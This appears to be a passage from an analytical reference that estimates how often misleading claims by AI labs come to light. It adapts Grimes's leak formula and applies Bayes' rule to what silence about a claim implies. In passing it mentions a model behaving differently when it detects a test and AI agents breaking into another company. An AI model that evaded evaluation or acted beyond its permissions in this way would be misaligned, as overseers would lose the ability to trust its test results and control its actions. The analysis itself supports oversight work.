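Known-cases bias affects Grimes's estimate as much as it affects any list of scandals. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out that the three cases include no secret that people are still keeping. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, made the same objection and added that nobody can count the missing cases. Leaving them out makes people look more likely to reveal secrets than they are. Grimes accepted that this was possible but thought the other cautious assumptions more than made up for it. The OpenAI figure has the same bias but lacks those cautious assumptions, so it may well be too high.

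The number of people who knew is also mostly guesswork. Hagen argued that an organisation's size is a poor guide to how many of its staff know a particular secret. If only 300 people at the NSA understood what PRISM did, the leak rate per person was 100 times higher than Grimes calculated. Robbins thought the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens.

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) spells out the assumption that leaks are independent events and that a secret's age makes no difference. Independence is the most serious problem when applying this to AI labs, because people there influence each other's decisions to talk and respond to the same events. Several former OpenAI employees spoke up within weeks of each other once the company had withdrawn its threat to their equity, and one round of firings could silence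 many people at once. Suppose 100 people know a secret and each has a 0.13% chance of revealing it in a year. The chance that it comes out that year is 12% if they decide independently, but about 1% if they form ten groups of ten whose members always act alike.

People can also encourage each other to talk. The paper *Models for Managing Secrets* includes a model in which the likelihood of disclosure rises with the square of the number of people who know. Under that model, a lab that restricted a secret to ten people instead of 100 would cut the risk by a factor of about 100, rather than the ten implied by the simple formula. *The secret may be to keep fewer secrets* (2010), a post about company secrets on the blog The Noisy Channel, gives another reason why small groups may be safer than the formula implies. Employees of a large organisation often have less of a stake in the organisation's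 success, so each of them may be more likely to leak.

Grimes also assumed that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, but Hagen showed that this was not true even of PRISM. In 2006 an AT&T technician, Mark Klein, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. The programme was acknowledged only after Edward Snowden provided documents in 2013. A lab employee who says that a system card is wrong, without a test log to prove it, may likewise fail to expose the misleading claim.

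Grimes made a separate mistake with groups that shrink as members die or leave. A reader, nmrqip (2016), noticed in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the chance of exposure in these groups' curves eventually fell, which would mean that an exposed secret could become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over time as the group changes. The formula for a group of constant size was already correct.

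None of these objections makes it plausible that 400,000 participants could keep a hoax secret, but they matter much more for small groups. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022) argues that this kind of reasoning can't rule out a secret that only a few people ever need to know. Many misleading claims by labs would be secrets of that kind.

### Allowing for secrets that never come out

In Grimes's formula, every secret comes out if people wait long enough. The evidence on corporate fraud suggests that most do not. The formula also covers only leaks by insiders, whereas outsiders can discover a false claim about a released model without any help from the lab. A second formula deals with both problems:

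P(t) = d(1 − exp(−ht))

The detection likelihood, d, is the share of misleading claims that anyone ever exposes. The remaining share, 1 − d, stays hidden permanently. The claims that are eventually exposed come out at a yearly rate h, which equals 0.693 divided by their median delay in years.

For example, if d is 0.33, the estimate from the Arthur Andersen study, and the median delay is 18 months, then h is 0.693 ÷ 1.5, or 0.46 a year. After six months, 21% of the claims that will ever be exposed have been, which is 7% of all misleading claims. After two years, the figures are 60% and 20%. After five years, 30% of all misleading claims have been exposed, and almost none of the rest ever will be.

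The early record is not enough to determine d and h. Suppose instead that 90% of misleading claims are eventually exposed, but with a median delay of 4.4 years. The share exposed after six months is again 7%, and after two years it is 24% instead of 20%. A dozen cases are too few to distinguish the two situations. After ten years, however, 71% would be exposed in this case and 33% in the earlier one. Labs have no ten-year record, so the estimates below rely on evidence from older industries for d.

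The formula also treats h as constant, which is unrealistic. One scandal can lead people to several other problems within weeks, as the Hugging Face breach did, while a lawsuit may reveal nothing for years and then produce a whole archive. More exposures will therefore probably come very early or very late than the formula predicts.

### Estimates for the four types of claim

The numbers in this table are this reference's own estimates, judged from the evidence in the earlier sections. They apply only to misrepresentations, not honest mistakes. Internal claims get two rows because the evidence about them conflicts.

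| Type of claim | Chance that a misleading claim is ever exposed | Median delay, if exposed | Chance of exposure within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released-model claim | 90% (60–95%) | 4 weeks after release (3 days to 3 months) | 90% (60–95%) |
| Process claim | 25% (10–45%) | 2 years (9 months to 5 years) | 13% (2–38%) |
| Internal claim, if hundreds of staff know the truth or outsiders can see traces of it | 60% (30–85%) | 6 months (3 to 18 months) | 56% (18–85%) |
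| Internal claim, if few staff know the truth and it left no outside traces | 10% (2–25%) | 3 years (1 to 10 years) | 4% (under 1% to 19%) |
| Claim of intent | 15% (5–30%) | 4 years (2 to 8 years) | 4% (1–15%) |

The figures outside the brackets are best guesses. In the last column, the low end of each range combines the lowest chance with the longest delay, and the high end combines the highest chance with the shortest delay.

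The 90% chance of exposure for **released-model claims** is meant for claims like a popular model's benchmark score, which many outsiders can try to reproduce. Users noticed the problem with Llama 4's leaderboard score in about three days, and Epoch AI published a much lower score for o3 about two days after the model's release. Because both of these claims were exposed, they are better evidence of how quickly exposure happens than of how likely it is. The 90% rests mainly on how many people have the means and motive to check.

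The chance is lower for claims about how often something rare happens, about a model that only vetted customers can use, or about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. The low end of the estimate is 60% mainly because Volkswagen's cars were on public roads for about five years before anyone ran the test that exposed them.

**Process claims.** The estimate starts from the one-third figure for corporate fraud and is adjusted down because private labs lack many of the investigators who catch fraud. Leaks and press attention probably make up for only part of that. The top of the range, 45%, matches the top of the confidence interval for corporate fraud. The bottom is 10% because Zakolyukina's model of manipulated accounts implied a much lower chance of detection than the Andersen study did.

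In the labs' own record, process claims took from less than a week to about two years to be contradicted, but slower cases have not had time to appear. Corporate frauds that come to light typically do so after about two years. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined a random sample from lists of well-known whistleblowers. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years and a mean of about seven.

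At least two-thirds of the 30 whistleblowers first reported what they knew within a year of discovering it. But half of them went to someone inside their organisation first, and many had to try again elsewhere. Much of the delay therefore probably came before the whistleblower found out, or after a first report that achieved nothing. All 30 eventually succeeded, so we can't tell from this sample how many people gave up.

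**Internal claims that many people could contradict.** The German wiki and Australian Medicare incidents each took 14 or 15 weeks to become public. The new information in Axios' November story about unreleased models had been known inside the labs for at most about three and a half months. OpenAI's 2023 security breach took at least 15 months to become public. A median of six months is a compromise between that older case and the recent ones.

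The 60% estimate is less certain. Volunteers found traces on websites from AI agents that they could not link to any company, so a visible trace doesn't always identify a lab. Many of the tens of thousands of cases labs were investigating in September had also not become public, though most were probably too minor to contradict anything a lab had written.

**Internal claims that few people could contradict.** If a dozen people know the truth and each has a 0.13% chance of revealing it in a year, Grimes's formula gives a 3% chance of exposure within two years. The table's estimate is 4%, slightly higher to account for lawsuits and outside investigators. DuPont and Takata, which held nearly all the relevant data, kept their secrets for about 20 and 14 years, so even a range that extends to ten years may be too short.

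The agents' messages inside OpenAI became public after about ten weeks, but only because the same agents had broken into another company. Otherwise they would have been typical of the 10% row.

**Claims of intent.** These estimates cover whether a lab meant what it wrote. A missed deadline is easy to spot, but usually only private messages can show that a lab never meant to meet it. Messages revealing what OpenAI's founders privately intended became public after seven or eight years, because of a dispute between two of the founders. The estimated chance of exposure is only 15% because most labs have not had a wealthy co-founder sue them.

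### How the answer changes with the inputs

The chance that a misleading claim is exposed within a short period depends about equally on the chance of eventual exposure and the delay. Under the best guesses above, a misleading process claim has a 4% chance of being exposed within six months. Doubling the chance of eventual exposure to 50% raises this to 8%, and halving the median delay to one year raises it to 7%.

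Over long periods, the delay has little effect on the share of misleading claims exposed. After ten years, 24% of misleading process claims have been exposed if the median delay is two years, and 25% if it is one year. The speed of exposure therefore matters when deciding whether to trust a system card from last month, but for a claim that has stood since 2023, the share of misleading claims that are ever exposed matters more.

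For process claims, the evidence does not rule out either a 2% or a 38% chance of exposure within two years. That range is wide enough to change whether a lab's executives would publish a false account of their testing. They would be taking a serious risk at 38%, but at 2% they could expect to have moved on to other jobs before anyone noticed.

### Published forecasts

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how often labs' misleading claims will be exposed. The closest forecasts are about how long labs keep new capabilities secret.

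In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, AI Futures Project guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. It also predicts that the first AI to match the best human experts at every cognitive task would stay secret for some months, with only a few teams, the leadership and security staff knowing what it could do. Two past cases roughly fit the guess. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for ten months. Redwood thought competition had since shortened these gaps.

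These figures are close to the six-month estimate for widely known internal facts, but they support it less than they seem to. Most of these secrets end when the lab chooses, because it wants to announce an impressive new model once the model is ready to sell. A lab doesn't have that commercial reason to announce that a safety claim was wrong.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it "somewhat unlikely, but plausible" that a lab could use AI to speed up its own research enormously without the public finding out. One reason it gives is that AI workers could replace many of the people who would otherwise know. A lab can record everything an AI system writes and erase its memory, which it can't do with an engineer. The essay also suggests that the public might dismiss an employee's warning as hype unless it came with proof.

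If that is right, the estimates for internal claims will become too high as labs automate more of their research. Suppose two people run a test that once needed ten. A leak is then about five times less likely under Grimes's formula, and about 25 times less likely under the model in which risk rises with the square of the group's size. But one person with a copy of the AI system's logs could prove far more than ten people relying on memory.

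Forecasters also doubt that outside checks will become universal. On Metaculus, they put a 60% chance on at least one frontier developer releasing a model in 2029 without outside tests for dangerous abilities (sandman, 2025, *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*). One such model would be enough, so this doesn't mean that most models will go unchecked. But it is a reason not to raise the estimate for process claims by assuming that every lab will soon have an independent evaluator.

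### What silence is worth

If nobody has contradicted a claim, that is some evidence that it is true, because a false claim might have been exposed by now. How much evidence depends on how likely exposure was. Let q be the chance that the claim was misleading before anyone had time to check it, and P the chance that a misleading claim of that type would have come out by now. If nothing has come out, the chance that the claim is misleading falls to:

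q(1 − P) ÷ (1 − qP)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. It assumes that nobody mistakenly "exposes" a true claim.

If ten of 100 claims are misleading, then under the illustrative figures from before (d = 0.33 and a median delay of 18 months), two of the ten are exposed within two years. Eight of the remaining 98 claims are misleading, so going two years without being contradicted reduces the chance that a claim is misleading from 10% to about 8%. Even with unlimited time, that chance would fall only to 7%.

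Now suppose the 100 claims are about a popular released model, with d = 0.9 and a median delay of four weeks. About nine of the ten misleading claims are exposed within six months. Roughly one of the remaining 91 claims is misleading, so the chance that a claim still unexposed is misleading has fallen from 10% to about 1%.

The next table does the same for each type of claim, using the best guesses above and starting from 10% each time.

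| Type of claim | After six months of silence | After two years | However long the silence lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released-model claim | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Process claim | 9.6% | 8.9% | 7.7% |
| Internal claim that many people could contradict | 7.2% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Internal claim that few people could contradict | 9.9% | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| Claim of intent | 9.9% | 9.6% | 8.6% |

For process claims, claims of intent and closely held internal claims, silence leaves readers with roughly the opinion of the lab that they started with.

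That makes the starting figure very important, but it is also the least certain number in the calculation. The 10% used here is only an example. Dyck and colleagues estimated that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, but also that 41% misreport their accounts, not counting clerical errors. Both figures count companies rather than claims, and a company that misreports one number may report hundreds of others correctly. But a lab has more reason to mislead people about whether its best model is dangerous than about most of what it publishes. In the illustrative example, two years of silence reduces a starting figure of 30% to 26%, and a starting figure of 2% to 1.6%.

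The absence of public criticism is also weak evidence if nobody has checked the claim. The 1% figure for released models applies only if outsiders tried to reproduce the result during those six months. The time since publication counts for little if a lab reports a score on a private test that nobody else can run, or for a model that only a few vetted customers can use. It also counts for little if the claim is deep in a long system card and no one has checked it.

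A clean record over many claims is better evidence than silence about one. Suppose a lab makes 100 process claims, each with a 10% chance of being misleading, and nobody contradicts any of them for two years. If the claims are independent, the chance of a clean record is about 28%, so a clean record would not be surprising even if ten of the claims were misleading. If the 100 claims were instead about released models that outsiders had tested, the chance would be less than one in 10,000. A reader could then be confident that far fewer than 10% of the lab's claims about its released models were misleading. But this would be much weaker evidence about the lab's process claims, because a lab that knows which claims outsiders can test has good reason to be more careful with those.
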